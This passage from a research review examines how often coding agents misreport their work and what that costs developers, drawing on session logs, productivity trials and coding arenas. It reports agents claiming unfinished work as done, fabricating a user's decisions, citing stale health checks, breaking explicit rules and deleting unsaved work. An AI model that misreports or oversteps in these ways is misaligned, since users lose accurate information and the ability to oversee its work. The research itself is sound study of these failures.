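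These answers are better evidence of what honest reporting would mean to working developers than of how much they want it. Choudhuri and colleagues asked everyone what they did not want AI to handle, which invited people to state limits. They do not report how many people raised each of the four conditions. They also caution that developers may describe capabilities they would not keep using in practice.

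Developers in the same survey picked the five most important of eight principles for AI tools, according to an earlier paper, *AI Where It Matters* (Choudhuri, Badea and colleagues, 2025). Reliability and safety came first, chosen by 85%, followed by privacy and security (77%), transparency (72%) and staying aligned with the user's goals (68%). A traceable record of the AI's output and the ability to redirect it were each chosen by 67%, and fairness and inclusiveness by 32% each.

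Everyone had to choose five of the eight principles, and few people chose fairness or inclusiveness, so the other six had to average 73%, whatever developers preferred among them. Transparency, at 72%, was therefore about average in that group, while reliability stood out. Speed and price were not on the list, so developers could choose transparency without giving up either.

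## Records of real coding sessions: how often agents misreport and what it costs users

The surveys depend on what developers noticed and remember. Logs of real coding sessions record what the agent did, what it reported and how the user replied, so researchers can check each report against the agent's actions. Several teams have used such logs to estimate how often agents misreport, how much follow-up a false report leads to and how users react.

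### Where the logs come from

Most coding sessions are private, and the public ones come from developers who install a logging tool and publish their conversations with an agent alongside their code. Tang and colleagues combined two sets of these sessions. The first has 14,789 sessions that developers exported with a tool called SpecStory between September 2024 and April 2026, mostly from agents inside a code editor. The second has 5,785 sessions from SWE-chat, a dataset in which the agent runs in a terminal (a text window for typing commands) and usually takes on larger tasks.

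*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) has since grown to almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public repositories, with about 229,000 user prompts. Roughly 69% of the data comes from Claude Code.

These collections are tiny compared with ordinary use. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a sample of GitHub Copilot records from June 2026 that covers 13 million sessions and 3.2 million users. Tang and colleagues studied less than 0.2% as many sessions. A small random sample would still be informative, but these developers volunteered. People willing to publish their prompts may have more experience with agents than other users, check the agents' work more closely or have less sensitive projects.

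### What developers object to

Tang and colleagues looked for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 read each session and recorded these episodes with supporting quotations. In a second pass, it discarded every record that the quotations did not support, leaving 16,118 of 29,896. Two experts read 200 of the remaining records and judged 93% of them genuine. They also checked 30 whole sessions for missed episodes and rated the method's completeness at an average of 1.77 out of 2.

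The model then sorted the episodes by type of failure, and its labels matched the experts' 84% of the time. An episode could have more than one label.

| What the agent did | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Broke an explicit rule or limit | 38.33% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 26.95% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.58% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.82% |
| Misdiagnosed the project or the problem | 11.56% |
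| Went beyond the request | 10.20% |
| Ran commands incorrectly | 2.87% |

Developers objected to broken rules more often than to anything else, and to misreporting somewhat more often than to faulty code. The ranking partly reflects which failures people bother to mention. Tang and colleagues point out that developers often fix small coding errors themselves without telling the agent, but tend to reply when it breaks a rule.

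Misreporting may also be undercounted. More than a third of the discarded records contained an accusation that the agent had not done something, and the model rejected them because the log might have been missing the relevant actions. Some of those accusations were probably correct.

In one of the episodes, a developer asked an agent to recheck a task item by item and confirm that everything was complete and working. The agent replied that all ten items were in place. The developer then tried the feature and got an error because the database lacked a column it needed. The developer had used a turn to ask for an accurate report, which is somewhat better evidence of wanting one than a survey answer.

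The records contain about 3,600 episodes of misreporting, roughly one for every six sessions. This count includes only false reports that a developer noticed and objected to.

### How many reports contain a false claim

To find false reports that nobody had challenged, Yang and colleagues drew 500 random sessions from SWE-chat and took one work report from each session that had one, which left 435 usable reports. One researcher checked the claims in each report against the session log, and a second verified the result. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37.24%); 62 of these had one such claim and 100 had two or more. The true share in the sample could be higher, because the logs were too incomplete to settle some claims.

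Many of the errors were minor. For example, one agent reported that a list had "infinite scroll" when the user had to press a "Load more" button. Transluce, an AI research organization, used a much stricter standard in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026). It used a language model to find sessions in which an agent made its work look more complete or better tested than it was, and counted a case as severe only if the misrepresentation was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as untested code going live. It found severe cases in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions.

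In one severe case, a user ran a planning process in which the agent was supposed to ask about design decisions and record the answers. The tool for asking questions was broken and returned sixteen empty replies. The agent invented an answer each time and saved the answers as the user's decisions. The user then asked where they had come from.

Users apparently don't object to many of the false claims in SWE-chat. Yang and colleagues started with 1,221 complaints about misreporting that Tang's team had identified in the dataset. Even if each complaint came from a different session, only about 21% of the 5,785 sessions would contain one. But 37% of the sampled reports contained a false claim. The sample included one report per session and excluded sessions the researchers had already used to develop their method.

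Some users presumably saw the error and thought it too small to mention. Others accepted the report and never found out, so their silence doesn't show indifference to honesty.

### Whether misreporting is becoming more common

Tang and colleagues found that developers objected less often over time. Between February 2025 and April 2026, episodes per 100 user messages fell by about 12, based on a linear fit. Over the same period, misreporting and broken rules made up a growing share of the episodes.

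Misreporting can make up a growing share of users' objections even as it becomes less common. Suppose 100 messages once led to 20 objections, including 4 about misreporting, and now lead to 8, including 2 about misreporting. Users encounter misreporting half as often, but its share of objections has risen from 20% to 25% because other failures declined faster.

Misreporting made up a larger share of episodes in terminal sessions (26.66%) than in editor sessions (20.36%), but users objected to it less often per turn in the terminal. Terminal sessions had only about 5 episodes of any kind per 100 turns, compared with 13 in editor sessions. That works out to roughly 1.4 objections to misreporting per 100 turns in the terminal and 2.7 in the editor.

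The evidence of a rising share is also weaker for misreporting than for broken rules. When the researchers analyzed editor and terminal sessions separately, the share of broken rules rose clearly in both. The share of misreporting also rose in both, but by amounts that could be due to chance. Part of the overall rise in misreporting may reflect the growing number of terminal sessions in the later months.

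Tang and colleagues suggest that training may explain why these problems have persisted while agents' code has improved. Model developers can automatically reward an agent when its code passes tests, but it is harder to measure whether the agent followed the user's rules or reported honestly.

Users who check less also object less, so a drop in objections doesn't necessarily mean that agents have become more honest. Baumann and colleagues found that the share of SWE-chat sessions in which the agent wrote practically all the committed code rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months. But users pushed back about as often in those sessions as in others, so they had not stopped checking altogether.

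### A fix in the wrong repository

Yang describes an agent that passed 225 tests but sent its changes to the wrong repository, which shows how mostly successful work can still lead to a false report. A contributor had opened a pull request, which is a request to merge new code into a project after review. The contributor's changes conflicted with the project's current code. The pull request tracked a branch (a line of work) in the contributor's fork, a separate copy of the repository.

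The agent merged the two versions, ran the tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded to a new branch in the main repository, so the pull request still pointed to the old code in the fork.

The user noticed that the pull request still showed conflicts and questioned the report. The agent inspected the branches and tried uploading to a different branch name, which changed nothing. It eventually found that it had been using the wrong repository, so it connected to the fork and uploaded the merged code there. This time it checked the pull request and confirmed that the conflicts were gone.

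The agent would have found the mistake if it had checked the pull request before its first report. Failing that, it could have reported that the tests passed, named the branch it had uploaded to, and said it had not checked the pull request. The work would still have been unfinished, but the user would have known where to look.

### What the follow-up costs

Yang and colleagues traced 286 cases in which a user challenged a report and the agent admitted or corrected the error. They counted everything that dealt with the problem, from the first false report to the last repair or check.

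| Follow-up per case | Mean | Median | Highest tenth, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| User turns | 4.29 | 3 | 9 |
| Agent actions (tool calls) | 35.19 | 19 | 86 |
| Recorded time, in minutes | 12.71 | 5.57 | 32.31 |

The typical case took under six minutes, and a minority of long cases raised the mean. These times cover only the minutes when the agent was responding or running commands. They leave out the time users spent reading, testing and writing, and include time when users may have been doing something else. The time users actually spent paying attention could therefore be longer or shorter.

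The figures also include work that an honest report would not have avoided. In the pull request case, the agent would have had to upload the code to the fork anyway. The false report added the time the user needed to discover the problem and any time lost looking in the wrong place. Yang and colleagues do not separate this added time from the repair work.

The 12.71-minute figure comes from follow-up cases, which users noticed and thought worth challenging. The 37% of reports with a false claim also include trivial errors and errors that nobody caught, so multiplying the two figures would not give the average time lost per report. An uncaught error may have no effect or may cause hours of work later, and logs that end with the session don't record which.

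Tang and colleagues estimate that developers lost only effort and trust in 90.50% of episodes. Another 8.44% caused damage that was easy to reverse, and only 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse, for instance when an agent rewrote a project's history and deleted unsaved work. These figures cover all seven types of failure and are less reliable than the others, because the model's severity labels matched the experts' only 64% of the time.

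Most episodes had minor consequences, but this doesn't show that agents are safe without supervision. In the 1,504 episodes with a logged fix, the agent fixed the problem unprompted in only 3% and after the developer objected in 91%. In another of Yang's cases, an agent reported that a live service was "deployed and healthy", but the health check had passed on the previous version. Anyone who believed the report would have wrongly thought that a fix was running.

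Software could take over some of the checking. Yang and colleagues built a detector, based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, that compares each claim in a report with the log. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims in their sample, and 91% of its alarms were correct. When the same model was simply asked to look for unfaithful claims, it caught 60%, and 79% of its alarms were correct. A detector that was reliable and cheap to run would reduce the advantage of an honest agent, because users could catch false reports without reading the log themselves. Yang and colleagues' detector has so far been tested only on SWE-chat.

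### Anger at the false report or at the broken code

Users expressed dissatisfaction more often when they had caught a false report. Yang and colleagues classified the emotion in 849 user messages from the follow-up cases and found dissatisfaction in 40.28%, compared with 17.90% of 849 random messages from other SWE-chat sessions.

Part of this gap arises because the researchers chose only cases in which a user had challenged the agent. When they left out the first challenge in each case, 30.71% of the remaining messages still expressed dissatisfaction, so users evidently stayed annoyed while the agent dealt with the problem.

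But these users may have been annoyed mainly because the software did not work. Of the 339 false claims the researchers could classify, 69.3% overstated what the agent had achieved, so the user typically faced both a false report and unfinished or faulty work. After an agent reported a fix, one user rebuilt and tested the program and found it "broken still". That might frustrate any developer, however carefully the agent had worded its report. Tang and colleagues also found that faulty code and misreporting occurred in the same session about 20% more often than expected by chance.

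The random messages are a poor comparison for this purpose because they include sessions that went well. To isolate the effect of dishonesty, researchers would have to compare users whose agent failed and claimed success with users whose agent failed at a similar task and admitted it. If the first group were much more dissatisfied, that would be good evidence that people object to the false report itself.

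A few cases come closer to separating inaccurate reporting from poor work. The agent that miscounted the items on a to-do list, for example, had created the new files correctly. The user still asked how the number had jumped, and the agent corrected the count in the project's records. Such cases show that some users challenge an inaccurate report even when the work is sound. Errors in which an agent misdescribes a number, an action or the result of a check made up 13.3% of the classified claims, but the researchers did not measure dissatisfaction separately for them.

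### How closely users watch and when they step in

In the Claude Code sessions in SWE-chat, users mostly corrected the agent after it had reported, which is when a false report can mislead them. Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back after it had finished in 45.7%. Pushback included any correction, rejection or report of a failure, a much broader category than the episodes Tang's team counted. The agents stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns.

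Anthropic's figures show that experienced Claude Code users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt more often than new users do. Interruptions usually come before the agent's final report, so they are more likely to concern its direction or scope than a false claim of success. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concludes that experienced users do not intervene much more often.

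The decline in manual approval has several possible causes too. Anthropic says the gradual change suggests "a steady accumulation of trust", but adds that users may just be adjusting the default settings to their preferences as they get to know the product. The people who like manual approval least may also be the ones who stay long enough to become experienced. Any of these could explain the decline even if users haven't found the agent's reports to be true.

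In *Sharp Tools*, an observational study from early 2025, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues watched 19 Microsoft developers use Cursor's agent on 33 real problems in projects they already knew. The developers followed the agent's work live for 84% of their prompts. After responses that changed code, they reviewed the changes themselves 67% of the time but read the agent's explanation only 31% of the time. The three who had used Cursor before read explanations only 18% of the time. The developers ranked detailed explanations of code changes last among the agent's features.

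These developers had little need for an accurate report because they had watched the work and could read the code. Honesty should matter least in that situation, and their behavior is consistent with this. But the tasks were short enough to finish within an hour, and the agent was far less capable than current ones, so we can infer little from the result about a user who returns to a large change after an agent has worked alone.

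Even so, false confidence bothered some of them. One wrote that the agent "never stopped thinking it knew how to solve the problem", although its answers were wrong. Another lost confidence in the agent because it would undo a change as soon as someone said the change was wrong.

The study also found that agents changed code after 38% of the prompts that did not ask for code changes. One developer was pleased that the agent had anticipated the next step, but another had to reject the changes and repeat the request more narrowly. In one session, the agent ran tests that nobody had asked for, which deleted a log the developer was reading. Another developer abandoned a problem after a long series of commands damaged the project's setup.

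Developers stopped the agent early in 39% of responses with more than three actions and in 9% of shorter ones. Some said they worried about losing track of its work, which may explain the difference, but longer responses also give people more time to step in. The study also couldn't show whether developers would have given up the agent over such behavior, because the researchers had asked them to use it for all their tasks.

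### Public complaints and silent departures

In a public complaint, *AI agents say "COMPLETED" after doing 80% of the job*, Dudek describes giving Claude Code specifications for 70 business processes. The agent wrote 261 test cases and marked the job as done before it was finished. Hasan and Biswas, whose work Yang and colleagues summarize, studied published research and incidents from GitHub, a site where developers share code and report bugs. Their categories of failure include false assurances, fabricated evidence and claims of actions that the records do not support.

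Such complaints show that some users care enough about false reports to write about them, but not how common this is. People who complain may also be heavy users. Dudek, for example, had spent months building software almost entirely with agents.

Users who leave without complaining are harder to find. SWE-chat links its logs to commits (saved changes to a project), so it may not record a session if the user abandons the work. A language model gave the recorded sessions an average score of 73.2 out of 100 for success. Baumann and colleagues calculated that the average would fall to 58.6 if unrecorded, abandoned sessions made up 20% of all sessions and each scored zero.

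Tang and colleagues followed projects from one session to the next. If a developer objected to something in one session, the chance of another objection in the next was 52%, compared with 34% otherwise. Misreporting also recurred more often than expected by chance. Some developers therefore kept using agents on projects where false reports had already caused trouble. But the calculation includes only projects with a next session, so it excludes everyone who gave up after the first.

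Account records would allow a better test. A company that sells a coding agent could check whether customers who catch a false report use the agent less over the following weeks than customers whose agent admitted a similar failure.

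## The METR productivity trials: measured speed and developers' own estimates

Users can hold false reports against an agent only if they notice how much time those reports waste, and developers may misjudge how they spend their time. In 2025, METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, timed experienced developers working with and without AI. AI slowed them down, but they believed it had sped them up. The tools in that trial are long out of date, and METR had trouble repeating it because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

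### The 2025 trial

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had over a million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour. Between February and June 2025, they completed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features. The tasks took two hours on average.

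Each developer first listed their tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed AI on 136 tasks and forbade it on 110. Because developers had to define each task before this assignment, they couldn't save the easier work for AI. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and most used Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

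Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut the time per task by 24%, and after the study they still estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine learning researchers a 38% cut.

With so few developers, the size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. But even a 2% slowdown would be far from the 20% saving developers believed they had made.

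The developers were reasonably good at estimating time in general. Their forecasts correlated with how long tasks took at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without. The times they reported for finished tasks also gave nearly the same slowdown as the lengths of their screen recordings. But they misjudged the difference AI made, which is hard to see from experience because nobody does the same task both with and without AI.

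### Time spent checking AI output

The researchers labeled screen recordings to see how developers used their time. In 44 recorded tasks with AI allowed, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. Three-quarters said they read every line of AI-written code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it. One developer tried for at least an hour to solve a problem with AI, then undid everything and solved it by hand.

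Reviewing and cleaning up AI output explains only part of the developers' misjudgment. In the 100-minute example, this work took about 11 minutes (9% of 119), while the developers' estimate was off by 39. Even if they had forgotten all of this work, that would explain just over a quarter of the error. The share could be higher, because the researchers labeled testing and debugging separately, and some of that time probably also went into checking the AI's work.

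Honest reporting would have saved only some of those 11 minutes, because a truthful report does not make clumsy code tidier, and developers who read every line have little need for a report. The trial is therefore better evidence that developers misjudge how AI affects their time than that false reports slowed them down.

After the study, 69% of developers kept using Cursor. Becker and colleagues doubt that mistaken beliefs about speed fully explain this, and suggest that some people may be trading speed for ease. One developer said that working with AI "felt like less effort", but another noticed no difference.

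### The second trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when more developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports separate estimates for the two groups.

| Trial and group | Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
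|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later estimates point to a speedup, but neither rules out a slowdown. METR considers them unreliable and thinks AI probably helped more than they suggest.

The main reason is that the trial lost the people and tasks that AI helps most. An increasing share of developers said they would not want to do half their work without AI, and some declined to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them by hand. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours without it. Others submitted tasks but did not complete the ones randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one developer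 completed none of those.

Agents also made time harder to measure. Developers often worked on something else while an agent ran, so they had trouble reporting how long a task had taken.

### What the refusals reveal

Turning down paid work reveals a preference. METR's second trial paid developers $50 an hour for work they chose themselves, on their own projects, but barred them from using AI for about half of it. A developer who declined gave up $50 for every hour of work to keep AI for that half. If nothing else about the trial deterred them, AI must have been worth at least $100 to them for each hour they would have had to work without it.

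The true value may be lower for some of them, because they may also have disliked describing tasks in advance and recording their time. Some of those who declined at $50 an hour might have accepted the $150 that METR paid in the first trial.

It is unclear from the refusals why developers wanted AI so much. The one who withheld 20-hour tasks evidently cared about speed. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber, and walking is more tiring as well as slower. A third was torn about taking part because "I really like using AI!" Most of the original developers kept using Cursor after it had slowed them down as a group, so a refusal to give up AI doesn't prove that it saves time.

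As with the Stack Overflow figures on AI use, developers were choosing only between AI and no AI, so their choices don't show how much they value honesty. Someone who values an agent at $100 an hour might still value a truthful one at $120.

METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. METR considers this weak evidence. The sacrifice was hypothetical, and a language model estimated most of the relevant pay data from each person's employer and location.

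### Agents at work in 2026

Two larger studies from 2026 use natural variation instead of random assignment. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) analyzes about 300 million work events at 718 firms, recorded by a company that sells software for tracking engineering teams. The firms adopted AI at different times, partly because security and legal approval took longer at some of them. The paper compares changes in work at firms that had adopted agents with changes at firms that had not yet adopted them.

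After firms adopted agents, their engineers added 30% more lines of code and opened 23% more pull requests. But the number of completed work items did not clearly rise, and the estimates rule out an increase above 12%. Chen and Stratton attribute this to code review. Reviews took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

This is the clearest measurement of checking and rework in these studies, and much of that work falls on reviewers rather than on the developer who used the agent. The study does not show how much of the extra review was due to inaccurate reports. Reviewers would also need more time if agents reported honestly but made larger or worse changes.

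The other study, *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026), tests whether developers get more done with a more capable model. In June 2026, a U.S. export control directive cut off access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. Most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored about 11 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks. The study followed 297 of these developers before, during and after the suspension and compared them with 8,908 who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5.

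Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (interval −1.4 to +4.3), so the effect may be zero. Hua found no clear increase after five other model upgrades either. The share of pull requests that failed an automated check hardly changed after the upgrades, so that measure showed no sign of less rework.

But a merge is a poor test of whether an agent's work was good. The same person opened and merged about 95% of the pull requests that Hua examined closely, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. If an agent falsely reported success and the developer believed it, the merge would count as finished work. The merge rate also had little room to rise, because developers were already merging over 90% of their pull requests.

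The developers' choices after Fable 5 came back also reveal a preference. In the three days before the suspension, 82% of their pull requests named Fable 5, but in the two weeks after access returned, only 27% did. Many of them apparently found a lower-scoring model good enough for everyday work. But Hua had selected people who tried Fable 5 in its first three days, and some of them were probably just curious. Price, speed and usage limits may also have kept them from returning.

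A stronger model can still save a lot of time on a suitable task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot experiment, gave participants eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster, and randomly assigned them either Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight. Everyone had AI and the same task, so participants could not withhold work from the study or refuse to work without AI.

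This is consistent with Hua's result. A program can nearly always be made a little faster, so a better model has room to outperform an older one, whereas Hua suspects that developers mostly hand over tasks that the older model could already do. The studies also measure different things. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) reviewed research on coding assistants and found 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes, with a typical study using five.

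### Passing the tests and satisfying the maintainers

Buyers who can't measure an agent's effect on their own work often look at benchmark scores. Many coding benchmarks count a task as solved if the agent's code passes automated tests. In March 2026, METR (2026) published a comparison of these scores with the judgment of maintainers, the people who decide what goes into an open-source project.

Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes to their own projects' code. The changes came from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, and all but a small side sample had passed its tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had previously accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore treated 68% as the highest approval rate a model could reasonably reach,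 so a model with a 34% approval rate scored 50%.

Even with this correction, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. Scores based on their decisions were about 24 percentage points lower than those based on the tests. Some of the rejected code was merely verbose or ignored the project's conventions, but some broke other parts of the program or did not fix the original problem.

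The result matters for honest reporting because "all tests pass" can be true and still mislead a user who takes it to mean the work is ready to merge. If a benchmark scores only the tests, a company's agent gets no higher score for also reporting what the tests did not cover.

METR cautions that the agents had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise a change after feedback. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. More recent models may do better with maintainers, but the gap between benchmarks and real work remains in some settings. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

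### Do users undercount the cost of false reports?

If developers misjudge how much time AI saves them, they may also underestimate how much time they lose to false reports. They would then undervalue honesty, even when an honest agent would save them time.

The 2025 trial compared AI with no AI, so it does not by itself show that developers undervalue honesty when choosing between agents. A developer who overrates every agent by the same amount will still choose the better of two. Developers undervalue honesty only if they underestimate the specific work it reduces, such as checking the agent's output and dealing with failures they discover late.

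Of the invented agents A and B, the honest one, B, is the better choice whenever a check takes more than 6 minutes. If a check takes 15 minutes, a user who thinks it takes 5 will choose A and lose 9 minutes per task without realizing it, but a user who thinks it takes 8 will still choose B. A moderate error like the second user's could matter if the two agents were more closely matched.

There is some evidence that people overlook the work of using an AI tool. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, ran three experiments with 2,691 people on simple tasks such as arithmetic and short pieces of writing. People predicted fairly accurately how long the tasks would take them alone. They expected to need 43 seconds on average with a chatbot, but those who did the tasks with one needed 86. They spent about 49 seconds writing prompts and 38 seconds dealing with the answers,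 so the predictions seem to have left out much of this work.

Experience with AI did not correct the error. In the third experiment, people who had to use AI for the first two tasks chose it for 44.5% of the later tasks, while those who started without it chose it for 27.7%. The first group was also more likely to believe, wrongly, that AI was faster. The tasks took a minute or two and did not involve coding agents, so the results show only that such a bias exists.

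Workplace surveys can also miss time lost to AI simply because they do not ask about it. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of engineers' use of AI, asked how many hours people's own tools had saved or lost them. Their answers left out the time they spent on AI-generated material from colleagues. An agent could therefore look good on this measure even if its false reports took up a reviewer's afternoon.

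Other evidence suggests that developers do notice the time they spend checking code. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed developers at two points in time. 69% thought they spent less time on development tasks overall, and 82% thought they spent less time writing code. Reviewing was the only task on which they did not, on average, report saving time. One participant said that AI had increased the time spent wondering whether code was correct, maintainable and secure.

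People can also underestimate how much AI helps them. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes an earlier trial of GitHub Copilot in which participants estimated their productivity gain at about 35%, less than the measured gain. That trial used a small, well-defined task, whereas METR's developers worked on large projects they knew well.

False reports may be especially easy to undercount because most waste little time. The typical follow-up that Yang and colleagues recorded took less than six minutes, which a developer could easily forget by the end of the day. If the damage appears weeks later, the developer may never connect it with the report that hid it. Ratings given right after a task cannot include these later losses.

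Less experienced developers may most need accurate reports from coding agents, yet also be the most satisfied with the agents they already use. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) cites a survey in which this group reported both the highest productivity gains and the most difficulty reviewing agents' output. If they can't tell when the output is wrong, some of those gains may not be real, and they will see little reason to pay for a more honest agent.

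### Whether the 2025 result still applies

The 2025 trial tested tools that are now far behind, so its results may not apply to current ones. METR measures models by the length of the tasks they complete half the time, based on how long those tasks take a skilled human. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this length was about an hour in March 2025 and is now up to 27 hours for public models. Developers who say that AI makes them faster today are probably right, and METR thought so too by February 2026.

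Developers may still be wrong about how much faster AI makes them. In METR's 2026 survey, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, or taking 67% less time. The second trial found time savings of 4% and 18%. These results are not directly comparable, because the trial missed the tasks that AI helps with most, and the survey came later and covered different people. Respondents may also have counted tasks that they did quickly with AI but would not have done without it. When METR asked about the value of their work instead of their speed, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times as much.

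METR's own employees reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. METR tentatively suggests that they knew about the 2025 result and lowered their estimates accordingly. If so, people can learn to correct for the bias when they see measured times, but few buyers of coding agents ever see them.

Stronger agents could make false reports more or less harmful. They fail less often, so there are fewer failures to hide. But users also give them longer tasks, which take more time to check, and may understand the code less well. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), a user study of coding agents, reports in its title that productivity improved but understanding suffered. A user who doesn't understand the code has to rely more on the agent's report.

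None of these studies varied how honestly an agent reported while holding its capability constant, and no published trial appears to have done so. METR varied whether developers had AI and, later, which model they had. Hua also compared models, and Chen and Stratton compared firms with and without agents. Yang and colleagues measured how often reports are unfaithful, but they treated developers' perceptions of reporting accuracy as a separate question.

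Such a trial is now feasible. Researchers could give every developer the same agent and, for half of them, correct its reports using a detector like the one Yang's team built. The agent's code would be equally good in both groups, so any difference in the time to a working result would come from the reports. They could also ask the developers how much time they thought they had saved and what they would pay to keep their version. If the group with corrected reports finished sooner but would not pay more, that would be direct evidence that the market undervalues honesty.

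## Blind comparisons and ratings: what people pick between two answers

Surveys and time trials mostly compare AI with no AI, while coding arenas record choices between AI systems. On these websites, people compare the work of two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Voters don't know each model's maker or price, so neither can sway them. But they judge within minutes, and a false report may take much longer to discover. Users whose reactions help companies decide which version of an agent to release also judge within minutes.

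### How a coding arena works

*The Next Stage of AI Coding Evaluation Is Here*, by LMArena (now called Arena), describes how voting works on the company's Code Arena. A person types a request such as "Build a markdown editor with dark mode". Models plan the work, create and edit files, and produce web apps that the person can open and use. The person compares two of these apps and votes, considering whether each one works, is easy to use and matches the request, and how it looks.

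The Bradley-Terry model, described in *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025), is the usual way to turn votes into ratings. Under this model, each AI model *i* has a strength *β<sub>i</sub>* and beats *j* with probability *e*<sup>*β<sub>i</sub>*</sup> / (*e*<sup>*β<sub>i</sub>*</sup> + *e*<sup>*β<sub>j</sub>*</sup>). The ranking orders the AI models by the strengths that best fit all the votes.

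On December 4, 2026, the web development ranking from Arena (2026) covered 165 models and was based on 218,358 votes. GPT-6.2 Astra led with 1,854 points, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol with 1,836, and Claude Fable 5.2 was sixth with 1,771. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of being preferred, so voters would pick Astra over Sol about 53% of the time and over Fable about 62% of the time. A single rating combines everything that influenced the votes, so readers cannot tell from it how much of Astra's lead comes from working features and how much from attractive design.

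### What voters can judge

Earlier research that Zhuo and colleagues cite found that people often misjudge whether code is correct unless they run it. In one of their examples, two models wrote plausible code for a photo gallery, and only running it showed that just one gallery worked well. Their arena, BigCodeArena, therefore runs the code and lets voters test and edit it. It also waits until both results are ready before showing them, so that voters don't favor the faster model. Code Arena displays apps while the models are building them, which may give fast models an advantage.

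Voters seem to reward apps that work. Arena reported in November 2026 that training a model using only the verdicts of an AI agent that operated the finished apps raised the model's rating by 50 points. A gain of that size means winning about 57% of comparisons with the original model.

Voters can judge only what they try. Suppose an agent reports that its markdown editor saves notes automatically and has passed all its tests. A voter can check the autosave by reloading the page, but checking the test claim would mean looking at what the agent ran, which few people would do for an app they don't intend to keep. BigCodeArena's voters could rate correctness, efficiency, maintainability, design and how well the model explained its code, but they had no category for whether the model's account of its work was true.

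Votes on code are also often close. According to *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), near-ties were more common in BigCodeArena (41%) than in Chatbot Arena (17.6%), where people compare ordinary chat answers. The paper suggests that voters also weigh qualities such as readability and interface design, which running the code does not settle.

Other arenas come closer to everyday programming. *Copilot Arena* collected more than 11,000 judgments inside developers' own editors, and its rankings differed from those of existing evaluations. Its voters compared suggested code completions, which don't include a report of the work done. SWE-Arena's *SWE-Agent-Arena* compares command-line coding agents working in separate copies of a project. Voters see the code changes and can send follow-up requests, so a careful voter could catch an agent that reported a change it had not made.

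### Ratings from whole sessions

Arena also scores agents on longer tasks, without asking users to compare two results. In its Agent Mode, each new session gets a randomly chosen model, and the user never learns which one. Arena estimates a model's effect by comparing outcomes in that model's sessions with the average across models. Because users don't choose the model, differences between the users each product attracts can't distort the result. In one week before the June 2026 launch, users gave the agents 160,480 tasks, about a quarter of which involved writing or debugging code.

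Arena bases its main agent score on four measures: how often users confirm that a task is done, whether they praise more than they complain, whether they accept the agent's response to a correction, and how quickly the agent recovers from its own failed commands. The first three depend on what the user believes. If an agent falsely reports success and the user clicks "approve", its score rises, while an agent that admits a gap in its work might get a complaint.

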